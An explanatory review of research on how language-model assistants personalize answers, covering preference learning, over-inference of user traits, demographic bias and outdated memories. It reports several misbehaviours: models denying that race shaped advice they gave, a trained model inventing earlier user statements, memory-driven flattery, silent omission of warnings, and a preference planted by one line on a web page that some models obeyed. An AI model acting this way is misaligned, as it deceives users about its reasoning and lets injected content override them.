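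The number of choices needed also varied between simulated people. The model for Halle Berry beat an untailored model after fewer than 20 pairs, while the one for Donald Trump needed 60. GPT-4's explanations describe Berry as following a ketogenic diet, and a single firm rule like that may be easy to detect, but this is a guess based on only two people.

### Learning what someone wants from a single answer

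Some systems learn only what the user wants in the current answer. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) describe one called UserAlign in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. It generates 20 possible answers to a request, or 40 images, asks the user to compare pairs, then selects one.

The test involved 960 people recruited online. Some followed their own tastes and others played an assigned character. The table gives the percentage of participants who preferred the selected answer or image to the one the model would normally have produced.

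| How the system made its selection | Food, 5 questions | Food, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign, own tastes | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| UserAlign, assigned character | 82.5% | 89.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Random questions, own tastes | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| No questions, random selection, own tastes | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

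Five questions can be enough to narrow 20 answers to about one. If each comparison eliminated half of the remaining answers, this would take four or five questions. UserAlign speeds up the elimination by assuming that users never contradict themselves or choose by mistake. That assumption is risky in longer sessions, because someone who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten comparisons.

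UserAlign's win rates are higher than the 67% from the volunteer study, but its task is easier. Its users compare some of the answers the system will choose from, whereas the volunteers' 15 choices were used to predict their preferences on new questions. UserAlign also starts again with every request, and a session took about seven and a half minutes on average, including the final comparisons. That might be worthwhile for designing a game character, but few people would spend that long to get a dinner suggestion.

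### Why the numbers differ

Much of the variation comes from who selects the evidence. UserAlign and Shenfeld and colleagues' system show people pairs that are meant to be informative. Facebook users click Like for their own reasons, and a model can learn only from those clicks. The traveller asking about Peru is more like the Facebook user, because nobody designed those three questions to reveal a preferred answer length. An assistant that only observes will probably learn more slowly than the experiments with selected pairs suggest.

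The benefit of selecting questions is sometimes small. In the experiments in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, five selected questions worked about as well as six random ones. Even the random questions asked directly about a quality such as humour, whereas a random pair of answers may differ in ways that don't matter to the user. Poor questions can still be wasted, however. The language model trained by trial and error asked eight simulated users the same three opening questions, none of which concerned anything those users cared about.

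Simulated users also make the task easier. The system built by Shenfeld and colleagues won 83% to 85% of comparisons after 10 to 20 choices by simulated users, but 67% after 15 choices by real ones. In the UserAlign study, some people played a character described in two sentences, who has fewer conflicting wishes than a real person. They produced higher win rates than people following their own tastes in all four conditions, although each difference was small enough to be chance.

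When the cold-start paper made its simulated users more talkative, the model trained by trial and error learned to invent things the user had said earlier. The simulated user accepted these inventions, though a real person would probably object.

Learning is also faster when tastes fall into a few patterns. Each choice between two answers can at best split users into two groups, so three choices can distinguish at most eight types of user, and seven choices at most 128. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each simulated user two traits, such as liking concise answers and liking formal ones, which made 84 types. Seven perfectly informative choices would be enough to tell them all apart, so it is not surprising that accuracy improved little after ten choices.

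Real tastes are less orderly, but some preferences do tend to go together. In the cold-start experiments, a version of the system that ignored these correlations did barely better than writing for the average user, no matter how many questions it asked.

Personalizing after a brief interaction can also help more when users fall into a few very different groups, because the default may then suit nobody well.

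### What 70% accuracy means

An accuracy of 72.7% compares with the 50% expected from guessing and the 67.2% from ignoring the user. A model with this accuracy still gets more than one choice in four wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get ten choices in a row right only about 4% of the time.

The win rate among the volunteers has a similar drawback. When tailored answers win 67% of comparisons, the untailored default is as good or better for the user in the other 33%.

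More data might not remove the remaining errors, since some come from variation in people's own choices. The model may also be unable to use the information it has. Tang and colleagues gave a trained model a description of each famous person that GPT-4 had written from the person's name, and the model predicted only 65% of the choices attributed to people it hadn't encountered in training. It predicted 59% when given two examples of the person's preferred answers instead, and 54% when given no information about the person.

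Averages also hide large differences between users. When Zhang and colleagues divided the people in PRISM into 50 groups by taste, their model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the groups. Some volunteers who tested Shenfeld and colleagues' system preferred the tailored answer almost every time. Others were close to indifferent, and the average of 67% greatly overstated the benefit of tailoring for them.

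## Tests of assistants that are told only a few facts about a user

Some systems learn from a record of the user's choices, but early in a conversation an assistant may have only a few passing remarks, perhaps about a job or a pet, and a request that seems to call for a personal answer. Researchers have counted the unsupported claims that language models make about users based on such remarks. They have also checked whether hints about race, gender or age change a model's recommendations.

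### How MirageBench works

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) presents MirageBench, a benchmark with 150 fictional users. Each user has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation, but the model sees only three short remarks. One user mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat that knocked over the coffee that morning.

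Of the 150 users, 50 fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another 50 defy one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and the other 50 do neither.

Each model performed six tasks for every user. It wrote a dating profile, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, wrote a letter of recommendation, chose a $100 birthday gift, described the user's home, and said what caused the user most stress. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four classes.

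| Class | What the claim rests on | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Something the user said | A user who went climbing enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | A user who watched anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | An association with a group | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | 10.5% |
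| Fabricated | Nothing | A climber with a cat wants a partner who shares a passion for adventure | 31.1% |

Claims classed as stereotype or fabricated count as over-inference. To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its labels. Their labels matched the judge's exact class 90% of the time, and matched on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time. A single annotator's labels can't show how much people would disagree with each other, but the judge doesn't seem to have applied the classes arbitrarily.

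### What the models claimed

Over-inference averaged 41.6% of claims, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Invention was about three times as common as stereotyping, so eliminating every stereotyped claim would still leave about three-quarters of the over-inference.

A model with a lower rate of unsupported claims can still make more of them in total. Over the same 900 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 4,500 unsupported claims. GPT-5.4-nano had a slightly higher rate, 38%, but made only about 2,900 because its answers contained fewer claims overall.

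The rate depended more on the task than on the model:

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Weekend plan | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

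The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 59%. A model can choose a gift based on a hobby the user has mentioned, such as a chalk bag for a climber. The remarks contain almost nothing about the user's home, so models invented details like warm lighting and a few plants, or used what they associate with the user's job.

The over-inference rate was 45% for stereotypical users, 44% for neutral ones and 37% for counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models over-inferred less about counter-stereotypical users than about stereotypical ones. About two-thirds of this gap came from fewer stereotyped claims and the rest from fewer invented ones. A remark about a 500-pound deadlift may give a model something more specific to write about than a typical hobby does, though the experiment didn't test this.

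The judge classified each claim from the three remarks alone, so the rate doesn't measure whether the guesses were true. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the models served unusual users better. Stereotyped guesses are presumably wrong more often about these users, because the researchers created them to defy stereotypes.

### How much of this is a fault

MirageBench always gives the model three facts about the user, so it measures how models behave at the start of a relationship, when they know the least. It can't show whether a model would invent less after ten or thirty facts, or how many facts would justify a particular guess.

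The instructions also encourage models to guess by telling them to be specific and personalized. Sun and colleagues did not test instructions to rely on stated facts or ask for missing ones. An assistant with these more cautious instructions might do better.

Some of the tasks are hard to do without inventing something. A user who asks what the model thinks their home looks like is asking for a guess and will recognise the answer as one. The benchmark even counts assuming that someone who asked for a weekend plan is planning a trip as fabrication, because none of the three remarks mentions travel. Invented achievements in a letter of recommendation are more serious, since an employer may believe them, and a model could avoid them by leaving blanks for the user to fill in. Without the home and letter tasks, the overall rate falls from 42% to about 34%. That is still high for tasks like choosing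 a gift, which people might well ask an assistant to do.

A correct guess counts as over-inference too. The four classes describe where a guess comes from, not how likely it is to be true. If 80% of people in some occupation rent their homes, "you probably rent" would be a stereotyped claim with an 80% chance of being right. Guessing from one late night that someone is a night owl counts as reasonable, although the evidence is weak. A developer deciding whether to act on a guess needs its probability as well as its class.

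When Sun and colleagues asked models to list what they could infer from the three remarks, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims were incorrect. They contrast this with the 42% rate of over-inference and argue that models know which inferences are unwarranted but make them anyway. The contrast doesn't show this, because an incorrect claim contradicts the user's profile, while an over-inferred one merely lacks support. A claim about houseplants, for example, could be over-inferred without being incorrect.

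### Whether a model can catch its own guesses

After each task, the model listed the claims its answer made about the user and sorted them into the same four classes. Models that found the least over-inference in their own answers tended to have the most, according to the judge. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge's figure was 49%. For Kimi-K2.5, the model's figure was 58% and the judge's was 43%.

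The correlation between the two rates across the 12 models was −0.60 (95% confidence interval −0.90 to +0.06), so there may be no real relationship. Much of the correlation came from two lenient models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The correlation among the other ten was −0.33.

A likely reason is that models differ in how strictly they label claims. GPT-4o-mini labeled nearly all of its claims reasonable, while Kimi-K2.5 labeled its own more strictly than the judge did. A low self-reported rate can therefore reflect either careful answers or lenient labeling, so comparing these rates isn't a reliable way to choose between models.

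The audit was more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Given one answer from the half with more over-inference and one from the half with less, the audit by Qwen3.6-plus would give the worse answer the higher rate about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 58% for Qwen3-8B but at least 75% for eight of the 12 models. A developer could have a model audit its drafts and rewrite those with the highest rates, using a separate cut-off for each model.

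### How guesses build up in memory

An unsupported claim about a user can do more harm if the assistant stores it, because it can then affect many later answers. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model keep a profile of a user and update it after each of eight messages. GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message and 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4-nano's average rose only from 14.5 to 15, because it replaced most of its entries at each update.

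The pilot used only two fictional users, and its instructions told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth is partly due to the instructions. The researchers never saw a model withdraw an inference because of later evidence, which is more telling, since the instructions allowed it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

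Sun and colleagues recommend marking each stored item as stated, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant could then treat an unsupported item as a hypothesis to check. They did not test whether these labels change how models behave.

### When a hint about identity changes the advice

An assistant's guess about a user's race, gender or age can change a recommendation without appearing in it, so the user may not notice and correct it as they could a false claim about their apartment.

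In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked chatbots to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, while others only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers used official statistics to find how many people of the user's race lived or studied at the recommended places.

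Stating a user's race shifted the recommendations strongly towards places with more people of that race, except for White users. Mentioning activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect had little or none.

The models often denied that race had played a part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5% Black when it had no hint about race. For Black users, the average was 36.5% when the model acknowledged the influence of race and still 17.1% when it denied it. Asking an assistant whether it has used a guess is therefore an unreliable check.

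Recommendations given without any hints weren't neutral either. They closely resembled those for White users, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get advice that reflected their background. Someone who wants to live among people of their own background may welcome the adjustment, but a person who mentions volunteering hasn't asked for it.

Hints can also conflict with what a user has said explicitly. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, generated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In some of them, the user stated an identity and then sent six messages about foods, drinks, hobbies or traits stereotypically associated with a different group. For example, a user might say he was a man and then ask about clothing design.

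The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe picked the wrong gender in up to 39% of these conversations. When White users had stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma 2 9B's internal activity matched the stereotype more often than the stated race.

The models rarely named the stereotyped group when a user asked directly, "What is my gender?" Stereotyping was more common in tasks such as writing a story about the user, but only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often. Stereotypes thus affected the models' internal activity more widely than their answers. Similarly, in the human experiments, people knew that Elizabeth was the doctor but still associated Jonathan with the job.

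### Why real conversations look different

Few people send six stereotyped messages in a row. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from PRISM and another dataset, added questions about salaries, government benefits, medical care, law and politics, and compared the advice given to different groups.

The group differences were small. Where they were statistically significant, the recommended salaries for the two most different groups differed by $342 on average and by at most $883. The two groups received different answers to at most two out of 50 yes-or-no questions.

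The models may have had little idea who the users were, because one ordinary conversation seems to give only weak evidence of a person's demographic group. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven demographic attributes from a single PRISM conversation, it did better than always naming the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

Yet the salaries recommended to individuals still differed by up to $20,000 depending on which conversation came before the question. The topic of that conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did, so someone who had asked about travel could receive a different figure from someone who had asked about job hunting. Irrelevant context may be a bigger practical problem here than stereotyping, and an audit that compares only group averages would miss most of its effect.

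The form of a hint also affects how much answers change. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 24 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when users stated the attribute in their message, in nine when the models were given real chat histories, and in only one when the background instructions included a name. A model may treat an explicit statement as a request to use it, as people often do when someone volunteers a fact about themselves.

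Different cues to the same identity can shift a model's advice in opposite directions. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, results favoured Black users with one type of cue and White users with another. A developer who tested only one type would have found a racial difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues about a third of the time.

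A hint about a user's group can also change a model's answer even if the model doesn't identify the group. OLMo 2 7B never guessed from African American dialect that a user was Black, but the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. An assistant that stored no guess about race could still treat these users differently because of how they write.

### One identity sentence beside a full history

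In the earlier answer-length example, a single choice removed most of the value of knowing someone's age group. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) tested whether models discount group information in this way.

Researchers gave three models a list of 25 films or songs that a real user had liked and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Because models often change their answers when a request is merely reworded, the researchers also tried three rewordings that contained no identity information.

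Change between lists was scored from 0, for identical lists, to 1, for lists with nothing in common. Rewording alone produced changes of 0.45 to 0.61. The identity sentence produced changes of 0.52 to 0.64, larger than the effect of rewording for every model and dataset, but only by 0.03 to 0.08. Without the rewordings for comparison, most of the ordinary instability in the lists would have looked like an effect of identity.

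The direction of the change is stronger evidence of stereotyping, because the models moved towards the typical taste of the user's gender or age group even though they had 25 examples of the user's own taste. Gan and Dong scored each item by how much more popular it was in that group than among all users. The identity sentence raised the average score in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.055 to 0.068 on a scale where the group's most popular item has a popularity of 1.

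It is unclear whether this made the recommendations worse, because Gan and Dong report accuracy only for lists produced with the identity sentence, not for lists produced from the history alone. A small shift towards the group could be justified if the history left some doubt about the user's taste.

Their remedy takes 30 items from the model, keeps the first five in place and reorders the rest to favour items less popular in the user's group. The adjustment is stronger for users whose history is unusual for that group. The remedy cut the shift towards the group's taste by 62%. The share of users whose top 20 included something they went on to like rose from 84% to 88%, although a measure of how well the list was ordered fell slightly. Penalising items popular with everyone made the shift slightly larger and lowered the share to 74%, probably because it removed popular items that suited the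 user.

A developer could also leave the identity sentence out when the history is already informative. That would remove its effect entirely, without any reordering.

Personalization can also leave out options that a user would have found useful. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested included fewer useful items when answers were based on a user's profile or retrieved memories. The missing options depended partly on the user's attributes.

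### Removing the influence of a hint

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to ignore demographics, but this can fail. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this instruction on film recommendations from small open models. It reduced the influence of identity hints only slightly on Qwen3-8B and sometimes increased that influence on Mistral 7B.

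Changing the model's internal activity worked better. This method averages the differences in activity between matched conversations with and without a hint, then removes the resulting pattern while the model writes its answer. On Qwen3-8B, it was up to nine times as effective as the instruction, partly because the instruction did so little. The strongest version lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 percentage points.

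Removing one attribute's influence without changing another's was harder. In seven of 18 tests with hints about two attributes, such as race and gender, the method significantly reduced recommendations associated with the targeted attribute. It left the other attribute's influence unchanged in only three of those seven. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model through an online service usually couldn't use it.

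Neplenbroek and colleagues used a similar technique to push a model's internal activity towards the identity that a user had stated. This largely overcame stereotypes that conflicted with that identity. When the user hadn't stated an identity, they tried pushing the model towards having no information about the user's identity, but its answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Correcting a model is easier when the user has supplied the right answer, which is a reason to let users see and edit what an assistant has inferred about them.

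Some of these inferences are worth keeping. In the film study, hints that the user was a child changed the recommendations of all five models, and Yan and colleagues point out that removing this influence could also remove protection from unsuitable films. Mistaking a child for an adult could expose the child to something frightening, which is worse than giving an adult a dull list of films. An assistant may therefore be right to act on weak evidence of a user's age, even though equally weak evidence of race wouldn't justify doing so.

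## Tests of assistants whose evidence is doubtful, outdated or off the subject

Even after months of interaction with a user, the information an assistant has stored may be ambiguous, out of date or irrelevant to the current request. More evidence would solve some of these problems. In other cases, the assistant already has the evidence it needs but uses it badly.

### Established, uncertain and revised preferences

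Dey and colleagues at Meta and the University of Southern California, who distinguished the five strategies described earlier, tested whether language models choose the right one. They call a preference *established* if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it, *uncertain* if the evidence for it is thin or ambiguous, and *revised* if newer evidence has superseded it.

One fictional user, Beverley, organises university reunions and usually books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion weekend, she writes that "we might push the boat out a bit" but hasn't decided, so her preference is uncertain. In the script behind the dialogue, her preference then changes to four stars. In the next conversation she asks for a reunion checklist, and an assistant that budgets for three-star hotels would be using an outdated preference.

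Beverley never told the assistant that she had settled on four stars, so her preference could still be called uncertain from the assistant's point of view. This has little effect on the scoring, because acting on the old preference counts as a mistake whether her new preference is uncertain or settled.

Three people read each of 500 dialogues and chose the reply they preferred. The table shows how their choices were distributed.

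| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit (act on the preference) | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Elicit (ask for what is missing) | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirm (check the guess) | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Hedge (offer options) | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate (change course) | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People wanted the assistant to act on an established preference and rarely wanted it to act on any other kind, but they disagreed about what it should do instead. For uncertain preferences, their choices split almost evenly among eliciting, confirming and hedging, so the researchers counted all three as appropriate. For revised preferences, the researchers counted every response except exploiting as appropriate.

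These people judged conversations between an assistant and somebody else. They didn't have to answer the assistant's questions, so they may have tolerated them more than a real user would.

### Models that recognise a good reply but don't write it

Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and four small open models, on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. In one test, each model picked from four replies, two of which used an appropriate strategy. In the other, each model wrote its own reply, and a panel of language models identified that reply's main strategy.

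| State of the preference | Appropriate when picking | Appropriate when writing | Written replies that mainly exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 59% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 52% |

The 83.1% for established preferences is weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that always acted on its stored preferences would score 100% in that row and 0% in the other two. The models acted on stored preferences less often as the evidence weakened, but not nearly enough. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, replied appropriately in only 62% of the uncertain cases and 68% of the revised ones.

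In a third test, the researchers told models which strategy to use, and the models followed the instruction on 95% of turns. The models could therefore recognise and write a suitable reply, but they tended not to choose one without being told to. When a preference was uncertain, they mostly didn't try to elicit or confirm it, although doing so would have given them useful evidence.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Many replies acted on the old preference and then added a question, such as a list of three-star hotels followed by "or has your budget gone up?" The main scoring rule usually counted these replies as exploiting. When the researchers gave credit for any appropriate element, scores rose to 49% for uncertain preferences and 57% for revised ones. Someone in a hurry might well prefer a mixed reply.

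The error rates are also a poor estimate of how often users would encounter the problem. The researchers designed the conversations so that 77% of the scored turns involved an uncertain or revised preference, which is probably far more than in ordinary use.

### Why prompting failed and how far training helped

The researchers tried five ways of improving the replies without retraining the models: explaining the strategies, supplying accurate notes on the state of each preference, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving worked examples, and picking the best of five attempts. None worked consistently. Worked examples helped most, but while they raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 percentage points, they lowered it for established ones by 3.4. Prompting mostly made the models more cautious overall, so they hedged even about established preferences.

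The accurate notes had almost no effect, although they explicitly identified which preferences were uncertain. This casts some doubt on Sun and colleagues' proposal to mark stored items as stated, inferred or unsupported. Developers could use such labels to write rules about when to use an item, but a model that only reads the labels may not change its behavior.

Simple classifiers applied to the internal states of the four open models could identify the state of the preference 80.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They could also identify the strategy the model was about to use. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the preference signal barely changed the choice of strategy. The models apparently encoded that a preference was doubtful, but this had little effect on what they wrote.

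Training the four open models helped more. Rewarding them for good replies raised their average share of appropriate strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the strategy represented inside the model to the percentages people had chosen for that state raised this share to 65.5%, and the share of replies that a simulated user accepted rose from 43.5% to 48.0%. The models also did better with unfamiliar users.

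The improvement is substantial, but simulated users still rejected about half of the trained models' replies. GPT-5.4 had an acceptance rate of 80% without this training, so a developer might gain more by switching to a stronger model.

### Preferences that don't fit the request

A preference can be certain and current but irrelevant to the user's request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that recommends fast tracks has remembered the preference correctly, but the tracks won't help the user sleep.

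The RPEval benchmark pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. The model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the whole answer. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models were instructed to judge whether each preference applied.

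The models did much better when the preference should have determined the answer, and GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time. When there were several preferences to judge at once, people got all of them right in 73% of cases, while no model did so in more than 6%.

Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the pattern is not consistent. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, yet the smallest model did worst when there was only one preference to judge.

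One proposed remedy is to use Bayes' rule to take into account how the user would have worded the request if the preference mattered. Suppose someone wants a strong rhythm in 80% of their music requests, which gives odds of 4 to 1. They ask for help sleeping in 1% of the requests where they want a strong rhythm and in 10% of those where they want something calm. A request for help sleeping therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/10, which lowers the odds to 4 to 10 and the probability that they want a strong rhythm to 29%.

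The method improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant. Because that set contained only failures, the second result doesn't show how many good answers the method would make worse. In both cases the method added no information about the user, which suggests that the models had been using the information they had poorly.

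*OP-Bench* (2026) measures three faults in assistants with memory: bringing up irrelevant facts, repeating the same facts, and flattering the user. Across 30 configurations, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. Existing corrections helped only a little and often lowered the assistants' scores on a separate test of long-term memory.

PersistBench, another 2026 benchmark, covers memories that leak from one area of a user's life into another and memories that make an assistant too agreeable. For example, an assistant might leak a memory by mentioning a user's divorce while helping with a cover letter, where the divorce is irrelevant no matter how much the assistant knows about it.

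If a benchmark contains only irrelevant preferences, a model that never personalizes can score as well as one with good judgment. *PairPref* (2026) avoids this problem by testing each preference in two situations, one where it applies and one where it doesn't. Its main score is the difference between the two situations in how often the model uses the preference, so a model that always uses it and one that never does both score zero.

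### When a correct preference removes a warning

Even a relevant preference can do harm if the assistant applies it too broadly. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with the preference in the traveller's example, which was for short answers. The researchers stored that preference in 100 scenarios where a good answer had to include certain critical information, then checked what the models left out.

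Some models dropped critical items, usually without telling the user. The omission rate rose sharply for the Gemini and DeepSeek models, but by at most ten percentage points for Haiku and Luna. In some tests the user had stated the preference, so better evidence of it would not have helped. The models needed a rule that a wish for brevity doesn't extend to warnings, so that an assistant still mentions altitude sickness to a traveller who really does like short answers.

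Some of the stored preferences didn't come from the user. The researchers planted one with a single line on a web page, and the Gemini and DeepSeek models acted on it almost every time. The source of the evidence matters far more here than the amount. An assistant should not treat a sentence on a web page as something the user wants, however often it appears.

### Preferences that hold only in some contexts

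A stored preference may also omit the circumstances in which it holds. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when working with Dr Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods when working with Dr Park, who favours them. An assistant that averaged the two preferences would not suit either collaboration.

The benchmark contains 756 histories of eight earlier conversations each. In every history, at least one conversation involves the same person, place or activity as the new request and reveals the relevant preference through the user's feedback. In a third of the histories, the user holds an opposite preference in another context, and in another third, the user's preference in the same context has changed.

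Kim and colleagues broke each preference into about three specific requirements and checked how many the models inferred. No model found more than 65% of the requirements, and at least half of what each model inferred was wrong. Human annotators had confirmed that the conversations expressed the preferences, so the models had enough evidence. But the models failed to pick out the relevant conversations and to work out what the user's feedback meant. Another eight conversations would help only if some came from the right context, and would also give the model more to sort through.

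Models had the same difficulty on the *PersonaMem-v2* benchmark (2025). They correctly inferred 42% of users' own preferences, but only 17.5% when they had to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's. Models with strong reasoning, such as GPT-5-mini, did best, and the ability to handle long inputs mattered less.

CUPID tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may do considerably better. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford project that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that most had weakened or no longer held within 15 months of publication.

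### Whether people want their memories used

In most of these benchmarks, the researchers or a language model decided when a preference applied, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) let users decide for themselves. Its 87 participants created profiles of themselves from their ChatGPT histories and corrected the profiles. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine of the participant's stored memories and one with none.

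| Instruction for using memories | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

On average, memories made little difference under the first two instructions and made answers less popular under the third, but the results varied widely between models. Under the second instruction, participants preferred the answers with memories from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them (60% to 31%). Participants had checked their own profiles, so inaccurate memories are unlikely to be the main reason. How each model used the memories in its answer probably mattered more.

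The researchers showed participants only the 15% of answer pairs in which memory had made the most difference, so the sample wasn't typical. For many ordinary questions, the two answers would be nearly the same.

Language models judging these pairs chose the answer with memories more often than the participants did. Among pairs where a participant had a clear preference, participants chose that answer 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a reward model that could see the memories chose it 81% of the time. A developer who relies on such judges could easily overestimate how much users like personalization.

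The researchers then trained a simple model on the participants' choices. It scored each pair on 12 features and learned how much weight to give each one. It correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people it hadn't learned from, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memories. On the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. An assistant could use such a model to add memories only when the model confidently predicts that they will help.

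People tended to prefer longer answers with more headings, and these two features, both unrelated to memory, had the most influence. People also tended to prefer answers with relevant memories and well-supported assumptions, and to dislike unwarranted assumptions about the user. Accuracy was 67.0% using only the features unrelated to memory, and adding the memory features raised it by about six points.

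There may not be much more to gain from this kind of data, because people's choices were not very consistent. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time, or 74% if their original preference had been strong. The model also learned one set of weights for everybody, so it can estimate when people generally want an assistant to use their memories, but not whether a particular user dislikes it.

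### Changes that users mention only indirectly

People seldom announce that a preference has changed. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. They say nothing about commuting, but an assistant should stop suggesting cycle routes for a while.

A life event can change a user's preferences in ways that aren't obvious. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct advice without ever saying so. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. For each question, the model chooses from five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

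The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history, so a model that ignored the history would probably do worse than chance. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. If errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong replies, the outdated reply would have made up 25% of them, but its share was higher for all 25 models.

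Two of the newest models did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the models remember what users said but fail to update their beliefs about them. However, the added sentence was also new evidence. An assistant can't tell from a promotion how someone wants to discuss whether it is better to be respected or liked, so in some cases the models may have had too little evidence.

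The researchers' data on people support some caution about life events. They asked 160 people to rate six preferences that a planned event might affect, then asked again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Any one preference shifted this much after roughly 6% to 15% of events, not counting cases where only one rating or all six moved that far. Some ratings might have moved even without the event, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

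An assistant that hears about a promotion would therefore usually be right to keep the old preference, but with less confidence, and it might check with the user before relying on that preference for something important. The benchmark can't reward checking, because none of the five replies lets the model ask.

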